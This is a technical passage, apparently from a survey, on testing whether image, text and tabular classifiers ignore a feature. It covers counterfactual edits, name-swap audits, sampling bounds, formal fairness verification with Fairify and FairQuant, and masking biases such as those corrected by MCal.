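If an edit leaves part of the feature in place, a model may pass the test even though it uses the feature. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) edited chest X-rays to change the patient's apparent race, which image classifiers can detect although doctors can't. A separate classifier recognized the intended race in 89% to 94% of the edited images. The edit may have failed in the rest, so an unchanged prediction on those images wouldn't show that the diagnostic model ignores race.

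An edit that changes more than the intended feature can cause a false alarm. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray. Two radiology readers assessed 800 of its images. When prompted to add edema, which is fluid in the lungs, the editor did so in 97% of cases, but 92% of the images with added edema also showed an enlarged heart. When Cooke and colleagues used the editor to test published diagnostic models, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others, which they interpret as shortcut learning. Some of these changes may have been correct, since a model should predict an enlarged heart if the edit has enlarged it. This explanation is less plausible for hernia, whose predictions also changed when the editor added edema.

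Unwanted changes can also hide a dependence. *PRISM* (2025) describes an X-ray editor that erased the patient's pacemaker when asked to remove an enlarged heart, but left it in place when asked to remove fluid around the lungs. Model B uses the hospital's mark only if there is a pacemaker. If an editor erased the pacemaker while swapping the mark, B's score would change from S to R. S and R agree in 74% of images, so most of the pairs that should reveal the dependence would show no change.

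Testers can measure these errors by asking people to judge the edits blind. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers accepted 93.3% of edits from a new X-ray editor and 82.1% from an older one, RadEdit, on the same 240 requests.

Control edits help show what the model is responding to. Besides swapping names such as Emily and Lakisha, *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* swaps "dedicated" for "committed", Harvard for Stanford, and Emily for invented words. If these edits affect the ranking as much as the name swaps do, the effect may have little to do with race. The university swap is an imperfect control because universities also have social associations.

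Ma and colleagues also measured how often a test built on edited inputs gives the wrong answer. They trained 1,000 classifiers on synthetic data, for which they could compute the true counterfactuals. Their test flagged 96.1% of the models they counted as biased and 22.0% of those they counted as nearly invariant. The second figure somewhat overstates the false alarms, because "nearly invariant" includes models whose expected output changes in up to a fifth of cases. On real X-rays the figures were about 96% and 15%, but the researchers relied on the image generator to judge which models were biased or nearly invariant.

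### UNMASK on text classifiers

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, a hypothesis with a word such as "never" is more likely to contradict its premise. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language classifiers, rely on such patterns.

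A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check that the two sentences share more than two words. Statistical filters reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns that reliably predict a label. For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove it while keeping the logical relation between the sentences. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the meaning. Rejected rewrites went back to GPT-4o with feedback.

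Ravuru and Srivastava then measured the average change in the probability of the label $y$ that the pattern predicts, where $x_j'$ is the rewritten version of $x_j$:

$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac1n\sum_j\big(p(y\mid x_j')-p(y\mid x_j)\big)$$

They count a pattern as used if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Each pattern got the same result in all three training runs. The table shows five of the patterns.

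| Pattern | Label it predicts | Mean change (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | −6.8 | yes | no |
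| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | −7.4 | no | no |

The last pattern has the strongest link to its label in the data, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that models do not necessarily use a strongly correlated pattern. But its average change of 7.4 points is larger than that of two patterns that passed, so it presumably failed only the significance test. It occurs in 1% of contradictions, which leaves few examples to test. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore the pattern.

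Errors in the rewrites could explain some of the effects. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label. A good model should change its prediction on the other six, which alone could lower the average by up to 6 points, close to the smallest effects that counted as use. The actual error is probably smaller, because three patterns moved RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points. In film reviews, removing sentiment words such as "awesome" while preserving the overall opinion changed BERT's predictions by less than 1 point on average, so rewriting a text does not by itself produce a large shift.

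When several patterns occurred in the same text, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on the effect of each one. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by about 24 points when GPT-4o removed interjections along with other patterns. This suggested that BERT used interjections, but the effect was not significant when GPT-4o removed only the interjections.

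The result also depends on the signed mean, so a pattern that raises the label's probability in some sentences and lowers it in others can pass the test. Ravuru and Srivastava are looking for shortcuts that match the correlation in the data, so they exclude patterns whose removal raises the probability. Someone who needs the model to ignore the pattern should count a change in either direction as a failure.

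### Chest X-rays from the other side

Radiographers usually X-ray a patient's chest from behind, or from the front if the patient is too ill to stand. A model can therefore use the direction of the X-ray as a shortcut for predicting disease. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten classifiers for effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained each classifier on data with a different strength of correlation between X-ray direction and effusion.

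To produce the other view of a patient, their generator first converts the X-ray into random-looking noise, using the true view as an input. It then reverses the process from the same noise, but with the other view as an input. The noise preserves most of what is specific to the patient.

Changing the view altered 11% of the effusion predictions when view and effusion were uncorrelated in the training data, and 47% when the correlation was strongest. Ordinary test performance would not have revealed this shortcut, because the classifiers' AUC, the probability of ranking a patient with effusion above one without, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images.

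The 11% flip rate is probably mostly due to editing errors, since a classifier trained without the correlation has little reason to use the view. After the view was changed, a separate classifier predicted the patient's original effusion status in only 72.6% of images. That classifier also makes mistakes on real images, so it is hard to tell how many edits changed the disease. The rise in flip rate across the ten models is strong evidence that the correlation leads models to use the view, because the same editor produced all the images. Someone testing a single model with an 11% flip rate would not know whether it used the view.

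The measured success rate also depends on the classifier used to assess the edits. When the generator added or removed effusion, the share of successful edits ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six published classifiers on identical images.

The main work in this test is building such an editor. Xing and colleagues first trained theirs on 223,414 X-rays. Adapting it to a second collection took only about 5,000 images, after which it changed the view successfully 99.3% of the time.

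### Name-swap audits of language models

In a 2004 study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names that sounded either Black or white, and the callback rates differed substantially. Researchers now use the same design to test language models.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied models that summarize résumés for a recruiter. They built 1,073 synthetic résumés from a US government database of job tasks and paired them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Four models from 2024 wrote 982,656 summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers ran every prompt twice to measure how much a summary changes when the name stays the same.

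Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then acted as judges and scored each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. If $k$ of the eight versions of an application reach the threshold for an interview, $k(8-k)$ of the 28 pairs of names get different decisions. For example, if one name fails and seven pass, the flip rate for that application is 7/28, or 25%. The table shows average flip rates with a threshold of 6 and summaries written by Gemma.

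| What the judge read | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

With the original résumés, some groups consistently received higher scores than others. With the assessment sentence alone, these differences disappeared under GPT-4o-mini and were negligible under Gemma, but the flip rate rose. The same applicant still received different scores under different names, in directions that cancelled out across applicants. An audit that compared only the groups' average scores would have missed this.

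Many of these flips may be random variation. Nghiem and colleagues looked for large changes in how assertive or subjective the assessment sentence was. Of the cases where swapping the name produced a large change, 72% to 88% also changed a lot when they ran the model twice with the same name. They conclude that name swaps mostly amplify differences in cases that are already unstable.

It is also unclear what a name swap changes, because a name can suggest ancestry, social class and culture at once (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). Other ways of indicating the same group can give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. It also describes a study in which Vohra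 and Ravikiran changed only the names in job applications, loan applications and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and switching the model from rating applicants to ranking them mattered about as much as the names did.

### What zero flips in a random sample shows

Suppose that swapping the feature changes the output for a fraction $p$ of all inputs. If a tester draws $n$ inputs independently, the probability of seeing no flips is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

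$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the prediction flips in none of 1,000 pairs, we can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is at most about 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

Model B's output changes only if the patient has a pacemaker, so its flip rate is 0.001. The probability that 1,000 random pairs include no flip is $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$, so a test of this size misses the dependence 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one flip, the tester needs

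$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2994.2,$$

which means 2,995 pairs. This is easy with a table, but hard when people have to check every edit. With 230 pairs, the number that Jung and colleagues kept from CelebA, zero flips would only show that the rate is below about 1.3%, and a test of that size would miss model B 79% of the time.

The bound also assumes that every edit works. If a tenth of the edits fail at random and leave the input effectively unchanged, the bound rises to about 3.3/n. It applies only to the population the tester drew the inputs from. In a heart clinic where one patient in five has a pacemaker, model B's flip rate would be 20%.

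A tester who suspects that pacemakers matter can sample only images that show one, and a single pair is then enough to show that model B uses the feature. Random sampling is useful for contexts that nobody suspects, but it finds rare ones slowly. The tester can instead check every possible input, which is easy for models A to E because they have only 16.

### Changing the mark alone or everything the hospital affects

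So far the tester has swapped only the mark, S. The table shows the percentage of images on which each model's score changes when the tester swaps S, P (the second trace of the hospital) or both.

| Model | S alone | P alone | S and P together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: R, but S when C is present | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C: R + P | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D: R + S − P | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| E: R + max(S, P) | 50 | 50 | 100 |

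Swapping S alone misses model C, flags D on every image, and flags E only when P is 0, because when P is 1 the maximum is 1 whatever the value of S. Swapping both traces flags C and E on every image but passes D.

Swapping S alone therefore tests functional independence, while swapping everything the hospital affects tests counterfactual invariance to the hospital. The second test works only if the tester includes everything the hospital affects. A tester who did not know about P would swap only S, and model C would pass.

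Jung and colleagues found a real case like this. They trained a face classifier with a penalty for responding to their sex edits, which cut the flip rate on those edits from 10.26% to 2.53%. They then edited hair length, which correlates with sex but which the sex edits were meant to leave unchanged. The flip rate on the hair edits rose from 15.27% to 20.37%. The classifier had become less sensitive to the characteristics changed in the sex edits and more sensitive to a proxy for sex. They excluded hair length from the sex edits because they do not regard it as an effect of features such as a beard or jaw shape. Someone who thinks that social convention makes sex a cause of hair length would have changed it too.

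A model whose predictions stay the same when names are swapped might still infer race from the rest of the text and use it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research that found a language model can infer an applicant's demographic group from the prose of a résumé, even without a name.

Some inputs should be changed together because they reflect the same fact. A patient has only one heart rate, so *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* speeds up or slows down the electrocardiogram, the pulse signal and the blood-pressure recording by the same factor. Changing one signal alone is a secondary test. If the prediction changes, the model may rely on that signal, or it may only be responding to the disagreement between recordings.

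When it isn't clear which traces of the hospital belong together, the tester can swap S alone, then swap S and the other trace together, and compare the results. If the model passes the first test but fails the second, it is using the other trace. If it fails the first but passes the second, as D does, it gives the same score for both hospitals only when the two traces agree.

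## Searching for a counterexample and proving there is none

Swapping the feature in randomly chosen inputs can only put an upper bound on how often the output changes, so it can miss a rare dependence like model B's. Functional independence means that every pair of inputs differing only in the feature gives the same output. A single pair with different outputs, called a counterexample, refutes it. The tester can search for a counterexample instead of sampling pairs at random and, if the search finds none, try to prove that none exists.

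Models A to E have only eight such pairs for the mark S, one for each combination of R, P and C, so checking all eight settles whether a model ignores S. Real tables are too large for this. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) counts over 435 trillion possible applicants in the German credit data, which has 20 input columns. At a million predictions a second, running a model on all of them would take about 14 years.

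### Searching with gradients

Let $v$ stand for all inputs other than the feature, and let $g(v)=|f(1,v)-f(0,v)|$ be the change in output when the tester swaps the feature. A gradient search looks for a $v$ that makes this change large:

1. Start from a real input and compute the gradient of $g$ with respect to $v$.
2. Move $v$ a small step in the direction that increases $g$.
3. If an input has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
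4. Repeat until the decision flips or progress stops, then restart from another input.

Suppose the mark raises a model's score by $c^2$, where $c$ is the brightness of the image on a scale from 0 to 1. A search that starts at $c=0.2$, where the effect is 0.04, follows the gradient up to $c=1$, where the effect is 1.

Suppose instead that the effect is $1000\max(0,c-0.999)$. It also reaches 1, but its gradient is zero whenever $c$ is below 0.999, so only 1 random start in 1,000 gives the search a gradient to follow. After 1,000 starts, the search still has a 37% chance of missing the effect, which is no better than random sampling. Heo and colleagues use a gradient search during training to find the most harmful change to the unwanted features, and they note that it isn't guaranteed to find the worst case.

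Searching only near real data can also miss counterexamples. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) trained a small network on the Adult census data and checked whether similar people always got the same prediction. Under one definition of "similar", there were no counterexamples near any training example. But when they divided the whole input domain into regions, only 66% of the regions had no counterexamples.

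### Stating the problem for a solver

A proof has to cover a stated set of inputs $\mathcal D$, such as all records with working hours between 1 and 100. If $h$ is the model's decision, the claim is

$$h(s,v)=h(s',v)\quad\text{for all values } s,s' \text{ of the feature and all } v \text{ in } \mathcal D.$$

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifiers usually search for an input that violates the property. They use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. A solution is a counterexample, which the tester can confirm by running the model. If the constraints cannot all hold, the property is true for every input in $\mathcal D$.

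Most verifiers analyze one run of a network at a time, but a violation here is a difference between two runs. Khedr and Shoukry therefore place two copies of the network side by side and add an output equal to $|h(s,v)-h(s',v)|$. An ordinary verifier can then check whether this output is ever 1.

The networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear and the check is easy, but $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns of activity. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

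A construction from Wurm's paper helps to show why. It is a small ReLU network $M$ that counts how many of the $m$ clauses in a logical formula are true. If we feed its output into one more unit,

$$f=\max(0,\;M+S-m),$$

the result is always 0 when S = 0. When S = 1, it is positive only if some assignment makes all $m$ clauses true. So whoever determines whether $f$ ignores S also determines whether the formula has a solution, which is a famously hard problem. This is model B in an extreme form, because the context that activates the dependence is the answer to a logic puzzle.

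### Interval bounds by hand

Because exact answers are expensive, verifiers first try cheap bounds. Interval bound propagation passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Kim and colleagues give an example of a hiring network with two hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
h_1&=\max(0,\;2x+0.5s+1.2y)\\
h_2&=\max(0,\;-0.2x+0.7s+0.4y)\\
o&=0.2h_1-h_2
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ is an interview score from 1 to 5, $y$ is years of experience from 0 to 5, and $s$ is 0 for women and 1 for men. The network accepts an applicant if $o>0$.

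A weighted sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at its lowest value and each input with a negative weight is at its highest. It is highest when the reverse is true. The table applies this to all applicants with an interview score of 5 or 4, whatever their experience.

| Applicants | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Range of $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=5$, women | 10 to 16 | 0 to 1 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
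| $x=5$, men | 10.5 to 16.5 | 0 to 1.7 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| $x=4$, women | 8 to 14 | 0 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| $x=4$, men | 8.5 to 14.5 | 0 to 1.9 | −0.2 to 2.9 |

For $x=5$, both ranges of $o$ are above zero, so the network accepts every such applicant. This proves that the decision does not depend on the applicant's sex.

For $x=4$, the men's range includes negative values, so the bound doesn't settle the question. No man with this interview score actually gets less than 1.0. The range extends down to −0.2 because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires no experience, with the highest $h_2$, which requires five years of it.

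Symbolic intervals reduce this error by expressing each bound as a formula in $x$ and $y$, so the effects of a shared input can partly cancel. Kim and colleagues use them to prove that the decision is the same for men and women with scores of 4 and 5. No method can prove this for the whole domain, because a woman with $x=1$ and $y=3$ gets 0.12 and a man with the same record gets −0.48. Checking all 30 pairs by hand shows that the decision changes in six.

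If a region contains both accepted and rejected applicants, its output range includes zero. Comparing the ranges for men and women then cannot show whether sex affects any decision in that region, even if the ranges are exact and the network ignores sex entirely. Splitting the region helps, but with continuous inputs a thin undecided strip remains along the decision boundary.

One remedy is to track the difference between the two runs at every unit. If a network gives the feature no weight, all of these differences are zero, and the proof covers the whole domain. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds these differences and tightens the bounds by treating positive and negative differences at a unit as separate cases. Its 817 test problems include image classifiers, but these problems test whether small changes to any input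 cause only small changes in the output, not whether the network ignores a feature. The method can still fail to reach a verdict.

### Fairify and FairQuant

On a small enough region of the domain, many units in a network never become active. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, use this to make exact solving practical. Their tool, Fairify, works in three steps:

1. It cuts the range of each input column into pieces. This gave 201 regions for the German credit data, 510 for a Portuguese bank's marketing records and 16,000 for Adult.
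2. In each region, it computes interval bounds and deletes every unit that must output zero. If the intervals leave a unit undecided, a solver checks that unit separately.
3. It gives two copies of the smaller network to Z3, a general-purpose solver, with a limit of 100 seconds per region.

If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify deletes more units, choosing ones that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs. This can change what the network computes, so the proof covers only the reduced network, and the developer would have to deploy that version for the proof to apply.

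Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. Without pruning, Z3 could settle only one in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 within 30 minutes each, and three more when it had an hour and smaller regions. It found a counterexample in all 22, so it proved no network fair as a whole, but it did prove many individual regions fair. In one German credit network, for example, it proved 199 of 201 regions fair and found counterexamples in the other two.

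Kim and colleagues' tool FairQuant uses symbolic intervals instead of the solver. It starts with the whole domain and splits a region only when the bounds are inconclusive, halving the range of the feature that seems to affect the output most. From the fifteenth split onwards, it also tests up to ten random inputs in each undecided region and stops splitting that region if one is a counterexample. After 20 splits, it leaves the region undecided. It reports the percentage of the domain where it has proved that the decision stays the same.

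Kim and colleagues ran both tools on 32 networks, including the 25 from Biswas and Rajan. The table shows five of them.

| Data | Hidden units | Fairify: domain proved | Fairify: time | FairQuant: domain proved | FairQuant: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 300 | 3.7% | 35 min | 87.0% | 71 s |
| German credit | 9 | 3.0% | 8 min | 58.4% | 7 s |
| Adult | 128 | 0% | 33 min | 19.1% | 4 min |
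| COMPAS | 24 | 80.0% | 17 min | 97.3% | 0.01 s |
| COMPAS | 10,000 | 0% | out of memory | 97.6% | 101 s |

The number of input columns seems to matter as well as the number of hidden units. FairQuant decided the whole domain for the COMPAS data, which has only six input columns, even for the network with 10,000 hidden units. For Adult, which has 13 columns, it left 81% of the domain undecided for a network with 128 hidden units.

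FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, and Fairify found them in 20. On one German credit network, Fairify found none in 30 minutes, while FairQuant found nine in 1.24 seconds. It would have been wrong to conclude from Fairify's failure that the network ignored the protected column.

Kim and colleagues also tested two merged copies of a network with α,β-CROWN, a state-of-the-art general verifier according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). The verifier found counterexamples within seconds, but it stops at the first one, so it doesn't measure how much of the domain is affected.

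### Training a network to pass

Ordinary training often produces networks with counterexamples, so some researchers change the training. Khedr and Shoukry penalize a guaranteed upper bound on the difference between the outputs of two copies of the network. On Adult, the penalty raised the share of regions without counterexamples from 1.8% to 97.9%, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.3%. On COMPAS, the share rose from 47.2% to 100% and accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.1%.

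The penalty is broader than necessary because its upper limit covers all pairs of people, including those who differ in legitimate ways. It therefore reaches zero only if the network gives everyone the same score. Khedr and Shoukry check for this by reporting the share of positive predictions, which fell only from 20.8% to 18.1% on the Adult dataset.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid verifying the trained network. They start from a network with random weights close to zero and use Fairify to prove that it ignores the sensitive feature. Fairify succeeded on all six starting networks, in 2 to 38 minutes. Verifying these networks is much easier than verifying a trained one. The starting network for the census data was 75.4% accurate, about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

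During training, Zhang and Sun randomly replace some of the recorded values of the sensitive feature. They choose the replacement probability so that, on average, an update does not make the network depend on the feature. In their tests, swapping the feature never changed a prediction, and average accuracy was less than one point below that of ordinary training.

The paper describes the result as a formal guarantee for the trained network, but its argument supports something weaker. The argument concerns the expected update and treats each step as small enough for a linear approximation. A particular run can deviate from the expectation, and small errors can build up over many steps. The trained networks were checked only on the test data. Finding zero flips among the 6,512 people in the census test set limits the flip rate to about 0.05% by the 3/n rule, which is strong evidence but not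 a proof.

Another option is to choose a type of network that is easier to verify. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses networks built from logic gates, which translate directly into formulas that a solver accepts.

### What a proof covers

Biswas and Rajan take the range of each column from the training data, so their proofs do not apply to records outside those ranges. Within the ranges, a proof covers every combination of values, however implausible. One of their counterexamples is an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. A tester can add constraints to exclude such cases, but then has to be sure that the model will never receive them.

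A proof can also cover a much smaller domain. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate that the decision would be the same for any value of the sensitive feature, as long as the other inputs stay within a certain distance of the applicant's own. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the applicant check the certificate without seeing the bank's model. On the German credit data, producing a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average for networks with two hidden layers of two to eight units each.

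In the hiring network, an applicant with $x=5$ and $y=5$ scores 2.2 as a woman and 1.6 as a man. The network accepts both, so the proof for $x=5$ still holds, but an employer who ranks applicants by score would treat them differently. To rule this out, the tester has to prove that the scores are equal or bound the difference between them.

**The feature as a separate input.** A solver checking whether model B ignores S immediately finds the counterexample with C = 1, however rare pacemakers are. But the share of the domain affected can be a poor measure of how often the dependence matters. Half of the eight combinations of R, P and C have C = 1, so a tool that weights them equally would report a failure on 50% of the domain, although only 0.1% of patients have a pacemaker.

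For model C, the solver proves that S has no effect. The proof is correct, but the score still depends on the hospital through P. A tester who knows about P can require S and P to be equal within each copy of the network, so that both change together. The solver then finds a counterexample for C and proves that D has none.

If the feature is a separate column, deleting it from the model's inputs gives the same guarantee without a solver, and as Khedr and Shoukry point out, it also leaves the proxies in place. Verification is more useful for a model already trained with the column, or for stricter requirements. Biswas and Rajan, for example, can require the same decision for two people who differ in race and by up to five years in age.

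### Images, text and larger models

A hospital's mark in a known corner of an X-ray occupies a definite set of input pixels. Heo and colleagues pass intervals of values for such pixels through a network, which can guarantee that no change to them within a chosen range alters the prediction for a given image. The resulting bounds on the output become too loose in large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers. A guarantee for one image also doesn't apply to others.

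Proving that a model ignores a patient's race or a review's sentiment is harder, because no fixed set of pixels or words contains either one. The verifier needs a mathematical description of every pair of inputs that differ only in that concept. A tester could attach an image generator to the classifier and verify them together, but the proof would cover only the edits the generator makes, including its mistakes. For text, a tester could list the words that may replace one another, and the proof would cover only that list. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) proposes fairness certificates for language models that enclose the possible outputs in zonotopes, many-sided shapes that fit more tightly than boxes.

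The COMPAS network with 10,000 hidden units appears to be the largest ordinarily trained network for which a verifier has determined whether a feature is ignored over a whole domain. It failed, because changing race alters the decision on 2.4% of the domain. Khedr and Shoukry's trained networks that passed over the whole domain had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units each. Zhang and Sun trained a network with 8.4 million parameters, but its guarantee is based on their argument about expected updates, not on a check of the finished network.

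## Removing, repainting or shuffling the feature at test time

Verifiers cannot yet handle the large networks that classify photographs and X-rays, so testers often use a simpler method. They remove the feature, run the same model again and compare the results. They might cover or repaint a region of an image, or shuffle a column of a table so that each row gets another row's value. This takes about one extra prediction per example, and testers don't have to work out what the input would have looked like with a different value of the feature. However, the altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the feature is gone.

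### What to put in the gap

A tester can remove a word from a sentence and run the model on the shorter sentence. Removing a region from an image is harder because many image models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the whole image and need a value for every pixel. The tester therefore has to fill the removed region with something.

The usual replacement colour is black, whose pixel values are zero and so add nothing to a weighted sum. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this does not make black neutral when it covers only part of the image or when the network adds constants to its sums. They also tried the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and got much the same results as with black.

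Blurring the region avoids hard edges but leaves some of the information in place. When Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs, they could still roughly tell what the photographs showed. A blurred hospital mark is still a bright smudge in the corner of the X-ray, so a model that relies only on the corner's brightness would pass the test even though it uses the mark.

Inpainting uses a second model to fill the removed region with plausible content based on the surrounding pixels. The result can look natural, but the test then depends on what the second model paints.

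A vision transformer lets the tester remove part of an image without filling the hole. The model cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can delete the tokens for the unwanted region and keep the rest. The tester can only delete whole patches, so this may remove some of the surroundings too. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal the shape of the gap, so a gap in the shape of a person is still evidence that a person was there.

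### Removing patches from photographs

Jain and colleagues measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on labelled photographs from ImageNet. They then removed more and more patches from 10,000 test photographs, painting the patches black for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

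The ResNet's predictions changed quickly, even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With half of the patches blacked out at random, it assigned many photographs to a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions had little to do with the content of the photograph. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction, and when it did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

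Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They ranked the patches by the ResNet's gradients, which are an unreliable guide to what a model uses, so some of the "irrelevant" patches may have mattered. That could explain some of the changed predictions, but it hardly explains why the model predicted crossword puzzles, which look much like a photograph covered in black squares.

Dropping tokens accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the transformer as well, its predictions were still much more stable than the ResNet's, although less stable than with dropped tokens.

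The bias can mislead someone testing whether a model ignores a particular thing. Jain and colleagues took 21,634 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, that had people in them. They removed the people and checked whether the models still predicted the same other objects. The ResNet's predictions changed more than the transformer's. The comparison cannot show whether the ResNet relies more on people or only responds more to black boxes.

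Training the ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out greatly reduced the bias, but this produces a different model from the one under test.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. In one of their examples, a vision transformer finds a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when black patches cover other parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible.

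They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. Let $p_c$ be the share of unmodified inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after random masking. The bias is

$$D=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is zero if the shares are the same. For a model that splits unmodified images evenly between two classes, a bias of 0.17 means that masking lowers the share of one class from 50% to about 22%. A bias of 0.0007 means that it falls only to about 48%.

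The correction, called MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores $z$ with $Wz+b$. Sridhar and colleagues fit the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's original prediction on the full input. For a model with $m$ classes, this means fitting $m^2+m$ numbers, or only 20 for the four classes of brain scan. Fitting took at most five seconds in their tests of different training-set sizes. Because the bias from masking depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking.

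On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs did when it used a separate correction for each level of masking. With a single correction for all levels, it usually did worse than retraining. Retraining left a bias of 0.0007 on the brain scans, but 0.17 on a set of medical exam questions.

Sridhar and colleagues also found that leaving cells blank can produce bias even when a method has built-in support for missing values. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, accepts blank cells, but on two of the three tabular datasets, leaving cells blank produced more bias than filling them with the column's average.

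MCal requires the model's raw scores, which some commercial services do not provide. It can overfit when there are many classes, since it has to fit about a million parameters for a model with 1,000 classes. The bias measure compares only the overall share of each class. If masking moves as many images from "tumour" to "healthy" as the reverse, the measure is zero even if many predictions have changed.

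The main danger of using MCal to test whether a model ignores a feature is that it corrects every change after masking as if it were an error. Model D's score, for example, is R + S − P. Every marked image has S = P = 1, so its score is R, and erasing the mark lowers it to R − 1. A correction fitted to these images would add 1 to the score, and model D would pass even though it uses the mark. A tester should therefore fit the correction on masks that leave the feature alone before masking the feature. Even then, the result describes the model together with its correction.

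### Removing and adding objects with SPIRE

An image classifier trained on COCO detected the tennis racket in 86.6% of photographs that showed both a racket and a person, but in only 41.2% of those with a racket and no person. This suggests that the classifier uses the person, but the two sets of photographs may differ in other ways. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) tested this in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* using a method called SPIRE, which hides the people and leaves the racket visible. The prediction changed in 63% of the photographs.

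COCO comes with an outline of each object. To remove an object, Plumb and colleagues either fill the rectangle around it with grey or use an inpainting model to repaint only the pixels inside its outline. To add an object, they copy its pixels from another photograph and paste them in. In each case they avoid covering the object that the classifier is meant to detect, since a classifier should change its prediction if that object disappears.

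The grey boxes could themselves have changed the predictions. As a control, Plumb and colleagues masked objects in general, which changed the prediction in 10.0% of cases on average. The boxes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 63%. The control is not exact, because a person may need a larger box than the average object, and a larger box may have a larger effect. A grey box of the same size elsewhere in the same photograph would be a closer comparison.

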